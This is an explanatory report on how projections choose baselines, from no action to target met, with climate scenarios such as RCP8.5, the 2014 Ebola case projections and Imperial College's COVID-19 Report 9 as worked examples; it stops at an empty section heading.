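# No-action, current-policy and expected-response baselines in official projections and AI risk warnings

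## What a projection assumes about the response to a danger

A projection of a danger describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Some assumptions concern nature or technology, such as how fast a virus spreads or how much the planet warms for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Others concern how people will respond. Governments, companies and households tend to act on a danger once they see it coming, which changes the outcome, so anyone who projects the danger has to decide how much of that response to count. The assumed course of policy and behaviour is the projection's baseline. Official bodies use several conventions for choosing a baseline, ranging from assuming no response to assuming that every promise is fully kept. Anyone who publishes a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe has to make the same choice.

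Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives four central estimates of how far global temperature will rise above the pre-industrial average by 2100. The estimate is 2.7°C if governments continue their current policies and 2.6°C if they meet their emission targets for 2030 and 2035. It falls to 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets, and to 1.9°C if they do everything they have announced. The 0.8°C difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes from what the analysts assume governments will do, and it is more than half of the roughly 1.3°C of warming the world had seen by 2024.

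A projection that counts pledges can change even when emissions do not. When the Tracker's analysts removed the United States' targets because of the country's exit from the Paris climate agreement, projected warming in the scenario that counts pledges rose by 0.06–0.07°C. The current-policies projection excludes pledges, so the removal gave no reason to change it.

### Projection, forecast and warning

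A forecast states what its author expects to happen, all things considered. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls forecasts unconditional and projections conditional, but notes that both rest on assumptions about behaviour and policy. A forecaster includes uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast. Someone making a projection fixes the assumptions and reports what follows from them, usually without giving a probability that they will hold. The *Glossary* of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes the same distinction, describing projections as conditional on developments "that may or may not be realised".

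"If nothing is done, X" and "X will probably happen" are different claims. An engineer who writes that a bridge will fail within ten years unless somebody repairs it may still expect it to stand, because she may think repairs almost certain. Her report may even be the reason for them. It would count against her warning if the bridge were still in good condition in year eleven without repairs, but not if it were standing because it had been repaired. The two claims also need different evidence. She can support the first with evidence about the steel, but for the second she also needs to know whether the county has the budget for repairs.

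This makes projections harder to mark right or wrong than forecasts. The U.S. COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined the work of several modelling teams to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths months ahead. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of the Hub, reports that its performance depended both on how well the models were calibrated and on whether the scenarios came true. New variants repeatedly invalidated the scenarios' assumptions, after 22 weeks on average. When a projection's assumptions fail, it can be far from what actually happens even if the model is sound. The evaluation also lists uncertainty about human action among the reasons nobody can forecast an epidemic more than a few weeks ahead, which helps to explain why modellers use projections.

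In practice, people blur the distinction between projections and predictions. According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". Headlines routinely turn projections into predictions. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C with countries' pledges included. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) uses the lower figure. The phrase "on track for" presents it as a forecast, although it depends on governments keeping their pledges.

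Specialists use "projection" in different senses. At a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the epidemic modeller Marc Baguelin complained that people lump projections, scenarios and worst cases together as "forecasts". Baguelin used "projection" more narrowly than the IPCC does, for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant, and "scenario" for cases in which they change. This report uses "projection" in the IPCC's broader sense.

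People publish warnings about a danger so that others will act on them. A warning that works changes the danger it describes, which can make any projection or forecast it contains wrong. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, studied this with a simple epidemic model in which people cut their contacts in response to information. When the simulated population reacted to the current level of infection, the peak was about 8% lower than with no reaction. When it reacted to a forecast of the peak, the peak was about 12% lower. The percentages depend on the parameters, but the ordering held across the settings they tried. They point out that a forecast that defeats itself in this way might be desirable if the aim was to change behaviour.

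### From no action to target met

The baselines in common use fall into a rough order, from least response to most:

- No action: nobody responds to the danger, or the analyst leaves out one specified response.
- Enacted measures only: laws and regulations already on the books take effect as written, including any dates on which they expire.
- Present arrangements continued: what governments do today goes on, even where the law says that it will stop.
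- Announced measures added: the analyst also counts plans that governments have put forward and not yet adopted.
- Expected response: the analyst adds a forecast of what people will do beyond anything enacted or announced.
- Target met: governments reach a stated goal, whatever that takes.

The split between enacted law and present arrangements comes from US budgeting, the field in which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes one scenario for enacted measures and another that adds announced ones. Other fields often distinguish fewer baselines. The European guidebook on air-pollution inventories, EMEP/EEA (2023), has three steps: "without measures", "with existing measures" and "with additional measures". Under its guidance, analysts run all three on the same economic projections, so that differences between the results reflect the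 measures rather than different growth assumptions. The first step also covers what would have happened if countries had taken no action. Such a no-action baseline leaves out measures that already exist, so it clearly doesn't describe the future.

A reader cannot tell from the word "baseline" alone which response to a danger a projection assumes. Under the IPCC's definition, a baseline or reference scenario may assume no climate policies, the policies in place when the study was done, or those policies plus planned ones. It may also leave out adaptation, the ways people adjust to a changed climate. An earlier edition of the IPCC glossary (IPCC, 2014) described baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that were not meant as predictions.

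The line between enacted and announced measures is partly a matter of judgement. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, gives one workable test from UN climate reporting. The stricter case counts measures that are "funded, legislated and implemented", while the looser one also counts policies that a government has announced but not yet fully funded or implemented. With planned measures included, the European Union is projected to cut its net emissions by 54% between 1990 and 2030, against a legal target of 55%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU emissions cuts stall despite nearing 2030 target, warns new report* (2026). The figure comes from the European Environment Agency's *Trends and projections*, which describes the EU as "still on track" and stresses how much depends on carrying out the plans in full. The cut is likely to be smaller if they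 are not.

In a target-met baseline, the analyst starts from the outcome and works back to the response it would need. UNEP's scenario with the least possible overshoot of the 1.5°C limit has warming peak at around 1.7–1.8°C in the middle of the century. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that would take emission cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, while current pledges, kept in full, would deliver 5–8% and 11–15%. The comparison shows how much further countries would have to cut emissions, but not how likely they are to do so. Projections built on pledges also leave out the likelihood of the response. *Approach and methods for estimating emission levels*, a technical paper from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), makes no assumptions about how likely countries were to fall short of their pledges.

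Only expected response has no fixed place in the order. It ranks near the top if the analyst thinks governments will do more than they have promised, and it can fall below current policy if the analyst thinks they will retreat. Retreat is a real possibility, since Climate Action Tracker describes the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back climate action "at a staggering level".

### Who responds

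A response to a danger can come from governments, firms or individuals, and a baseline can include one of these while omitting another. Governments pass laws, spend money and issue orders. Firms change what they make, how they make it and what they sell, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because of prices, liability or reputation. Individuals change what they do, for example by staying at home during an outbreak or buying a different car.

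A projection "with no new policy" usually holds only the first of these constant. Power companies may keep building solar farms because solar is cheap, and the analyst can still count those farms while assuming that the law stays the same. Another analyst may, just as legitimately, use "no action" to mean holding all three constant. If what firms and households do on their own reduces the danger, the second analyst's estimate will be higher. The two will seem to disagree about the danger, even if they only hold different things constant.

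Epidemic modelling can assume the reverse, that the government acts but the public may not follow. Baguelin's example of a "reasonable worst case" kept the policy fully in place but assumed poor but still plausible compliance with public-health measures and poor uptake of vaccines.

The three kinds also mix. Runge and colleagues separate interventions, which some decision maker controls, from uncertainties, which nobody controls. But they acknowledge that vaccine coverage is both, since it depends on a health agency's campaign and on how individuals respond to it. The label can also depend on the reader: a vaccine recommendation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is an intervention for that agency and an uncertainty for a hospital. No single baseline, then, seems to suit every audience. The agency needs to see the outcome with and without its own recommendation, while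 the hospital needs a best guess about what the agency will do.

### From projections to a forecast

Projections and forecasts are linked by a short formula. Let $H$ be the harm in question and let $r$ stand for each possible response in turn. The all-things-considered probability of harm is

$$P(H) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(H \mid r)$$

The overall chance of harm is the chance of each possible response multiplied by the chance of harm given that response, added up over all the responses. The responses must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Projections supply numbers like $P(H \mid r)$ but normally leave out the weights $P(r)$.

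Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of causing serious harm if nobody responds, a 12% chance if the response is modest and a 3% chance if it is strong.

| Response | Chance of the response | Chance of harm given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Modest | 60% | 12% | 7.2% |
| Strong | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
| All together | 100% | | 11.1% |

The forecast is 11.1%, and the no-action figure is 30%, which is 2.7 times as large. Both are correct, and two authors may agree about every line of the table even if one publishes "30% if nobody acts" and the other publishes "11%, all things considered."

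The same table shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Even if every possible response removed the harm completely, the first row would still contribute 3% to the forecast, so the no-action figure could be at most ten times the forecast. In general, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance of no response, so it can be large only where inaction is unlikely.

A second author might accept the same three projections but be more pessimistic about politics, assigning a 50% chance to no response, 40% to a modest one and 10% to a strong one. The sum is then 15% plus 4.8% plus 0.3%, or 20.1%. The two authors agree about the danger itself, but their forecasts differ by a factor of almost two because they disagree about how governments, firms and the public will respond. More research on the hazard would not settle that disagreement.

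Runge and colleagues endorse combining projections into a forecast if the scenarios together span the real uncertainty and each has a likelihood. Few sets of projections meet both conditions. When the researchers classified the first 17 rounds of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub by purpose, they found none designed to be combined into a forecast. Climate Action Tracker's four figures could not be combined into a forecast even if each were given a likelihood, because none of the four scenarios describes governments repealing measures now in force.

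The term $P(H \mid r)$ is also easy to misestimate. People respond more when a danger looks worse, so the cases in which nobody responds are not representative of all cases. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that, left alone, it causes harm half the time if severe and a tenth of the time if mild. The no-action projection is the average, 30%. But if people always act when the signs are severe and never when they are mild, the chance of harm in the cases without a response is only 10%. Using 30% in the "no response" row would then overstate the forecast. Calculating the forecast separately for the severe and the mild danger and averaging the two results avoids this error, but it requires an estimate of how strongly people will respond to each.

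## No-action baselines: epidemic projections with no response

Anyone making a "no-action" projection has to decide whose action to leave out, and whether to assume no action at all or only no more than is already happening. Modellers made these choices differently in two well-known projections, of Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, and headlines presented both almost as forecasts.

### No action at all, or no more than now

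The term "no action" has long been disputed in US environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their proposals, and for decades federal regulations had them compare each proposal with "no action". The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that issued those regulations, explained the term in a memorandum known as the "Forty Questions".

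CEQ (1981) gave "no action" two meanings. When an agency updates the plan for land it already manages, "no action" means continuing the existing plan. This baseline still includes rangers fighting fires and issuing grazing permits, because CEQ considered a comparison with no management at all "a useless academic exercise". For a decision on whether to permit a new project, "no action" means that the project does not go ahead. The first meaning is close to "business as usual", a label people have also given the high-emissions climate pathway RCP8.5.

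CEQ added a rule that an agency's no-action case should include what other people would predictably do as a result of its inaction. For example, if refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead to a new road and more lorries, the no-action case should include the road and the additional lorries.

CEQ now marks the memorandum as withdrawn. In January 2026, it finished removing the regulations that the memorandum explained (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program records that CEQ withdrew 18 guidance documents on 29 June 2026, calling many of its old documents obsolete or inconsistent with current law or policy. CEQ may still reissue some of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026).

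The council also seems to have changed its view of the comparison's purpose. In 1981 it wanted agencies to analyse "no action" even when a court or Congress had ordered them to act, because the analysis gave decision makers a benchmark. In February 2025 it told agencies to consider "no action" only where that was "feasible". A no-action scenario can be a benchmark without being feasible, and neither of the epidemic projections below would easily have met the 2025 condition.

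### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola in West Africa, 2,914 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model built at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to estimate how many more cases those two countries would have.

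In the model, a newly infected person incubates the virus for about six days on average and is then infectious for six more. Patients in a treatment unit each infect fewer than one other person on average, as do patients who are kept at home with precautions and buried safely if they die. Patients at home without effective isolation infect more people. They were the large majority, with only 18% of patients in the Liberian scenario in the two safer groups at the outset.

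Meltzer and colleagues fitted the model to cases reported up to late August, then projected cases "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". The model projected about 8,000 cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. They also thought that many cases were going unreported. Experts' estimates of the hospital beds in use were about 2.5 times what the model implied, so the researchers multiplied the projected cases by 2.5, which raised the January projection to 1.4 million.

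Most of the increase is compound growth. Combined cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, which would turn 8,000 cases at the end of September into roughly 390,000 by 20 January. Cases in Liberia were doubling faster, every 15 to 20 days, which pushes the total higher. Small early changes in behaviour can therefore make a large difference to the final number.

This is "no action" in CEQ's first sense, with the response held at its August level. Existing treatment units stay open, but nobody adds to them. The projection also assumes that West African families keep nursing the sick and burying the dead as before, though they had strong reasons to change.

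The same paper includes runs in which the response grows. In one, the share of patients in the two safer groups rises to 70% by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. Other runs vary the date when treatment units begin to expand. New cases peak at 1,335 a day if expansion begins on 23 September, and at 4,178 if it begins a month later. If it begins two months later, new cases reach 10,184 a day by 20 January, when the run ends. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" if governments carried out the measures they had just announced.

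They did become so. The blog emptywheel (2015) put the total at about 21,000 cases as of 11 January 2015 and praised the modellers for a "remarkable achievement". The fair comparison is with the uncorrected projection of 550,000, because 21,000 is a count of reported cases. That projection was still about 26 times as large.

That gap may combine the effects of the relief effort, behaviour change that might have happened without it, and extrapolation error, so it does not isolate either the model's error or what the relief effort achieved. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the improved outlook to new treatment units, home-care kits and education, but also to "significant behavioral change" in the affected populations. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model against about two weeks of new data and found it within 9% in both countries, which is good evidence of its accuracy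 only over that period. They suggested limiting such projections to about three months, and 20 January was nearly five months beyond their data. Another model from the same period, described in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, let hospitalisation and safe burial change over time, so growth could slow without a new policy being specified.

Even the CDC later described its baseline loosely. By January 2015 it was saying that its September estimates had shown what could happen "if nothing were done", although they had assumed that existing efforts would continue. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), released with the estimates, had been clearer. It explained that they assumed no change in current conditions, and called them "a warning and a call to action".

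Press reports varied in how they qualified the projection. The headline of Sheridan (2014), *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, states no condition, though the text calls the figure a worst-case scenario. Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* gave the condition, that efforts did not increase at all, and quoted the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, saying that a surge of effort could "break the back of the epidemic". Infection Control Today went further, reporting that the numbers were based on August data, left out the US relief effort and did "not reflect current conditions".

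"Worst case" is the wrong name for a no-action projection. Meltzer and colleagues assumed that transmission would stay at its August level, but it could have risen, for instance if overfull treatment units had turned more patients away. A no-action projection can be a mid-range estimate of how the disease would spread under an unlikely assumption about how people respond. Calling it a worst case suggests that the disease would have to spread unusually fast for the projection to come true.

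### 510,000 deaths in Great Britain

On 16 March 2020 the COVID-19 team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), known as Report 9. The team simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic (a quantity called $R_0$) and that 0.9% of those infected would die.

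Ferguson and colleagues projected that, with no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, the virus would infect 81% of the population. It would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting deaths caused by full hospitals. The CDC's baseline, by contrast, had kept the existing response in place.

They did not expect this to happen. They called the scenario "unlikely" when they introduced it, and said elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to. Under CEQ's railway rule, the no-action case would have had to include that predictable change.

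Most of the report is about what governments could do. The figures below are for Great Britain and assume an $R_0$ of 2.4. The ranges come from varying the trigger for distancing and school closures from 60 to 400 new intensive-care cases a week.

| Response | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation for about three months: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s | about 250,000 |
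| Suppression over two years: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same suppression with schools and universities closed too | 8,700–39,000 |

With mitigation, the projected death toll for the United States was 1.1 to 1.2 million. Even this projection relied on guesses about public behavior. Ferguson and colleagues assumed, for example, that 70% of households would comply with case isolation and 50% with household quarantine.

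In this model, deaths depend far more on the response than on the transmissibility of the virus. Raising $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 increases no-action deaths by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. The fatality ratio matters more than $R_0$, because its 95% range spans a factor of 3.5, from 0.4% to 1.4%. But the strongest and earliest suppression reduces deaths by a factor of almost 60 compared with no response.

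Readers of Report 9 could therefore take a figure below 50,000 if they expected Britain to adopt strict suppression, or 250,000 if they expected weak measures. Taking 510,000 as the forecast would be an example of what the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, which is underestimating how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming.

Some coverage encouraged that reading. Healthcare Purchasing News, a US trade publication, ran a headline about a prediction that COVID-19 would infect 81% of the US population and kill 2.2 million. The headline omitted the word "unmitigated", which appears in the passage the article quotes from the report. In a press statement quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020), Ferguson instead stressed that mitigation might halve deaths but would still leave health systems overwhelmed, so governments would need stronger measures for many months.

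Because Britain and the United States both took measures, their death tolls could test only a run whose measures resembled the ones actually taken.

### What people do without orders

Evidence from the United States in spring 2020 suggests that it is unrealistic to assume nobody changes their behaviour in an epidemic. Counties and states issued stay-at-home orders at different times, and some never issued one, so researchers could estimate the effect of the orders separately from voluntary changes. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall.

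To isolate the effect of stay-at-home orders, one study compared businesses in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a legal boundary. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, were not. Similar businesses on both sides lost most of their customers, and those under an order lost only slightly more.

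Other patterns in the data suggest that fear of infection kept people away. Visits began falling before most orders took effect, and they fell further where more people had died. Customers moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. Lifting the orders did little to bring people back. Activity had fallen by 8% when governments imposed the orders and rose by about 5% when governments repealed them.

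The study is a limited guide to what would happen without any policy. It measures visits to businesses, not infections. It also isolates only the effect of local stay-at-home orders, and people in Iowa had heard the same national news and official warnings as people in Illinois. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* raises the possibility that households take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe. If the Illinois order also frightened shoppers in Iowa, a comparison across the border misses part of its effect.

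Other work found a larger role for policy. Goolsbee and Syverson cite work by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state distancing policies, but they object that employment may have started falling before the policies began. A review of the American research in *Japan's voluntary lockdown* supports Goolsbee and Syverson. The exact share is debatable, but it looks indefensible to assume that people make no voluntary changes to their behavior in an epidemic.

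A textbook formula gives a feel for how much this could matter. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone mixes equally, the share $z$ of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

where $R$ is the number of people each case infects at the start. With $R = 2.4$ the share is 88%, a little above the 81% from Imperial's more detailed model. If people cut their contacts by a quarter and keep it up until the epidemic ends, $R$ falls to 1.8 and the share to 73%. If they cut them by half, $R$ falls to 1.2 and the share to 31%. If deaths fell in the same proportion, 510,000 would become about 425,000 in the first case and 180,000 in the second, which is lower than the toll under Imperial's mitigation policy. People who relaxed too early would lose part of the benefit, because the virus could spread again.

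Nobody knows which of these is nearer the truth. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* presents a later model of the epidemic and the economy, with a parameter for fear of infection. Fitted to data, this parameter implied a 14% drop in demand in customer-facing industries at the epidemic's peak. But the fitted value reflects the effects of policy as well as fear, so the researchers also tried values one-tenth and ten times as large, which gave drops of 1% and 77%.

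### Why modellers run the no-action case

A no-action projection is useful even if nobody expects it to happen, because modellers estimate the effect of an intervention by comparing the outcomes with and without it. In Report 9, projected deaths in Britain fall from 510,000 with no action to 250,000 with mitigation, so mitigation saves about 260,000 lives. Modellers estimated the effect of each month of delay in the Ebola response in the same way, by varying the starting date between runs.

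Report 9's recommendation did not depend much on its no-action projection of 510,000 deaths. The report rejected mitigation because peak demand for intensive-care beds would still have been at least eight times capacity. It also found that the relative effectiveness of the policies barely changed across values of $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 and fatality ratios from 0.25% to 1%. A no-action baseline can therefore be too high or too low and still lead to the correct ranking of policies.

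A no-action baseline is less reliable for estimating how many lives a policy saved. Later in 2020, Imperial researchers compared recorded deaths in several European countries with their model's estimate of deaths without interventions. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* presents the difference as deaths averted by the measures. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports that the model's estimate was 3.2 million deaths by 4 May, and that 470,000 of the averted deaths were in the United Kingdom.

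This subtraction credits the measures with every death that people would have avoided by being careful on their own, unless the modeller has already excluded those deaths. Suppose that private caution alone would have cut British deaths from 510,000 to 400,000, and that caution and mitigation together would have cut them to 230,000. Mitigation would then have saved 170,000 lives, not 260,000. To value a government's policy, the modeller should remove the policy and let everyone else respond, as CEQ's railway rule requires. Removing private caution as well would instead measure how dangerous the virus is to people who ignore it.

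### Withheld action and observed inaction

Because people respond more to dangers that look worse, past cases in which nobody acted are a poor check on a no-action projection.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dangers, half show strong early signs and half show weak ones. If nobody addresses it, a danger with strong signs causes serious harm 60% of the time, and one with weak signs 10% of the time. People act on 90% of the dangers with strong signs and 10% of those with weak signs.

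| Early signs | Dangers | People act | Nobody acts | Chance of harm if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 450 | 50 | 60% |
| Weak | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |

If something prevented people from acting on any of the 1,000, harm would follow in 300 of the strong cases and 50 of the weak ones. That is 350 in all, or 35%. But in the 500 cases where nobody did act, harm follows in only 30 strong cases and 45 weak ones, which is 75, or 15%. Writing $N$ for nobody acting, $H$ for harm and $s$ for the strength of the signs, the two numbers are

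$$P(H \mid do(N)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(H \mid s, N) = 35\%$$

$$P(H \mid N) = \sum_s P(s \mid N)\,P(H \mid s, N) = 15\%$$

In statistics, $do$ means that a condition is imposed rather than observed. Both lines use the same chance of harm at each level of severity. They differ only in the mix of cases, since half of all the dangers have strong signs but only a tenth of the neglected ones do.

A no-action warning is a claim about the 35% figure. Someone who looked up the neglected cases and found harm in 15% of them would be wrong to conclude that the warning was exaggerated more than twofold.

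The same mix of cases can make a good response look nearly useless. The 500 dangers that people acted on were mostly the serious ones, and 55% of them would have caused harm if left alone. If acting prevents four-fifths of that harm, the rate falls to 11%. The rate in the cases without action is 15%, so acting appears to reduce harm by only 4 percentage points, although it reduced harm by 44 points in the cases where people acted.

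Goolsbee and Syverson found the same problem in real data, but it biased their estimate in the opposite direction. When they compared visits to businesses with and without a stay-at-home order, the orders seemed to cut visits by about half. The estimate fell to a little over 7% when they compared businesses in the same commuting zone in the same week. Severe local outbreaks had both frightened customers and prompted governments to issue orders, so the first estimate had included the effects of fear.

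Comparing like with like also works in the imaginary example, where dangers with strong signs lead to harm 60% of the time without action and 12% with it. But the comparison depends on the 50 cases in which people saw strong signs and did nothing, and in practice there may be hardly any such cases. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that it could not determine how much fear alone would have changed behaviour because real-world data without interventions were lacking.

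## Business as usual: high-emissions climate scenarios

Climate projections usually run to 2100, which gives governments, firms and households far more time to respond than epidemic projections, which cover months. For years, scientists and journalists called the response they assumed "business as usual". In climate work, the phrase has had at least three meanings: no climate policy, policy frozen at its present level, or a continuation of present trends.

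Suppose a subsidy has been raising wind power's share of a country's electricity by two percentage points a year. With no climate policy, the subsidy disappears and companies build wind farms only where wind is already the cheapest option. With frozen policy, the subsidy stays the same, and how fast the share rises depends on costs. If the trend continues, the share rises by two points every year, even if the government has to spend more once developers have used the best sites. These cases could lead to very different emissions, which is one reason to be wary of the term "business as usual." The International Energy Agency now warns readers not to apply the term to its own Current Policies Scenario.

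In January 2020, two news outlets defined "business as usual" differently in articles about the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say* defined it as what the world will experience if current conditions continue. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* defined it as a world "with little or no climate mitigation". Many governments already had climate policies by then, so the two definitions described different futures.

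### How a high scenario got the label

Research groups run their climate models on a shared set of scenarios so that they can compare the results. In 2011 they had four, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs). Each is named for the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would be trapping in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5. The designers wanted breadth, and van Vuuren, Kram and colleagues (2011) wrote that for most variables the four pathways covered a wide range of the existing literature.

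RCP8.5 has the highest emissions of the four RCPs. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed a large population, fairly slow income growth, and only modest progress in technology and energy efficiency. Those assumptions lead to high energy demand and high emissions "in absence of climate change policies".

The lack of climate policy is only one of several assumptions that push emissions up in RCP8.5. An analyst could leave out climate policy but assume a smaller population and faster technical progress, and get a much lower figure. In its 2014 assessment, the IPCC placed scenarios without additional efforts to cut emissions between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, which puts RCP8.5 at the top of the no-policy range. RCP8.5 combined the absence of policy with unfavourable assumptions about many other factors, whereas Imperial College's projection of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths combined an unlikely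 assumption about behaviour with mid-range assumptions about the virus.

The label began with the scenario's creators, Riahi and colleagues, who described RCP8.5 as a conservative business-as-usual case. It probably spread partly because the other three pathways all involved some effort to limit emissions, which left RCP8.5 as the only no-policy case for researchers who wanted to compare climate policy with no climate policy. RCP8.5 was at the top of the no-policy range, but it came to represent the whole range, and many readers then took it as the future to expect.

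SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, reaches the same 8.5 watts per square metre in a very different world, with rapid economic growth and a population that peaks and then declines. Both scenarios require a great deal of fossil fuel, but they differ so much otherwise that they can hardly both be continuations of present trends.

### The dispute of 2020

In January 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and the climate policy researcher Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature* titled "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". They argued that reaching RCP8.5 would take roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Clean energy was becoming cheaper, and they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, while Inside Climate News put warming under RCP8.5 at 5°C.

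Hausfather and Peters feared that unreasonable baseline scenarios would make goals such as those of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are, Scientific American reported. Holding warming below 2°C means avoiding more than 3°C of warming if the baseline is 5°C, but only a little more than 1°C if the baseline is 3°C.

Other climate scientists were unimpressed by the comment. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, said the comment was itself misleading, and noted that Hausfather had already argued for about 3°C of warming, rather than the 3–5°C typically cited from past IPCC projections. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual", but did not think that would be a very substantive change.

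Later that year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario more directly in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They added up the carbon dioxide emitted since 2005 and found that the total matched RCP8.5 to within about 1%. RCP8.5 also agreed well with the emissions expected under current policies up to the middle of the century. They concluded that if RCP8.5 did not exist, "we'd have to create it".

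The match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, because cumulative emissions diverge slowly even when growth rates differ. According to Carbon Brief, global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. If emissions in two worlds started equal and grew at these two rates, the cumulative totals would differ by only 7% after 15 years. After 85 years, the world with faster growth would be emitting more than twice as much each year.

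Schwalm and colleagues calculated that if pandemic restrictions lasted until the end of 2020, emissions would fall by 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 1% of the total since 2005. They offered this as a reason to think that the pandemic had not made RCP8.5 less useful. But cumulative emissions are a poor guide to which path the world is on if they barely change when much of the world economy shuts down.

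The claim about mid-century would be better evidence if it were correct. Hausfather and Peters replied that it relied on high emissions from land use, such as deforestation, and that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were already heading below the RCP8.5 path. Their argument seems stronger, because RCP8.5's very high emissions late in the century come from fossil fuels, especially coal.

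### Testing the physics and describing the future

PCIC (2021), a briefing from a Canadian climate research consortium, asked in which contexts RCP8.5 is useful, and to whom. It is useful to physicists because it is extreme, even if they don't consider it likely. Climate models produce their own random weather from year to year, and the effect of a small rise in greenhouse gases can be hard to distinguish from this variation. A large rise gives a clear signal, which helps researchers compare models or look for thresholds in ice sheets.

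Results from high-emissions runs can also apply to milder futures. In these runs, the world typically passes 3°C of warming around the 2060s. A researcher can take the heatwaves or rainfall simulated at that point and report them as the effects of 3°C of warming, whenever it comes. The method works less well for things that respond slowly, such as sea level, which also depends on how long the warming has lasted.

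Readers of a study that reports crop losses "in 2090 under business as usual" will probably take those losses as what to expect, so the likelihood of the assumed emissions matters as much as the physics. If the study used RCP8.5, it projected losses for a world with no climate policy, a large population and heavy coal use. Even if the projections are sound for that world, they could still mislead a planner who has to decide what to prepare for.

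This criticism became US government policy in May 2025 through the White House's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order faults federal agencies for using RCP8.5, citing its implausible coal use, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. That is a fair account of what Hausfather and Peters argued. The text in the Federal Register also calls on agencies to be "transparent about the assumptions and likelihood of scenarios used". Agencies can readily state the assumptions, but likelihoods are harder to provide because the designers of emissions scenarios have generally declined to assign any.

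The order calls RCP8.5 a "worst-case scenario", a term that fits it better than it fit the Ebola projection. But RCP8.5 is a high case for emissions, and the warming from any given emissions is also uncertain. If the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate, lower emissions could cause as much warming as the average projection for RCP8.5.

### The scenarios chosen for the next round

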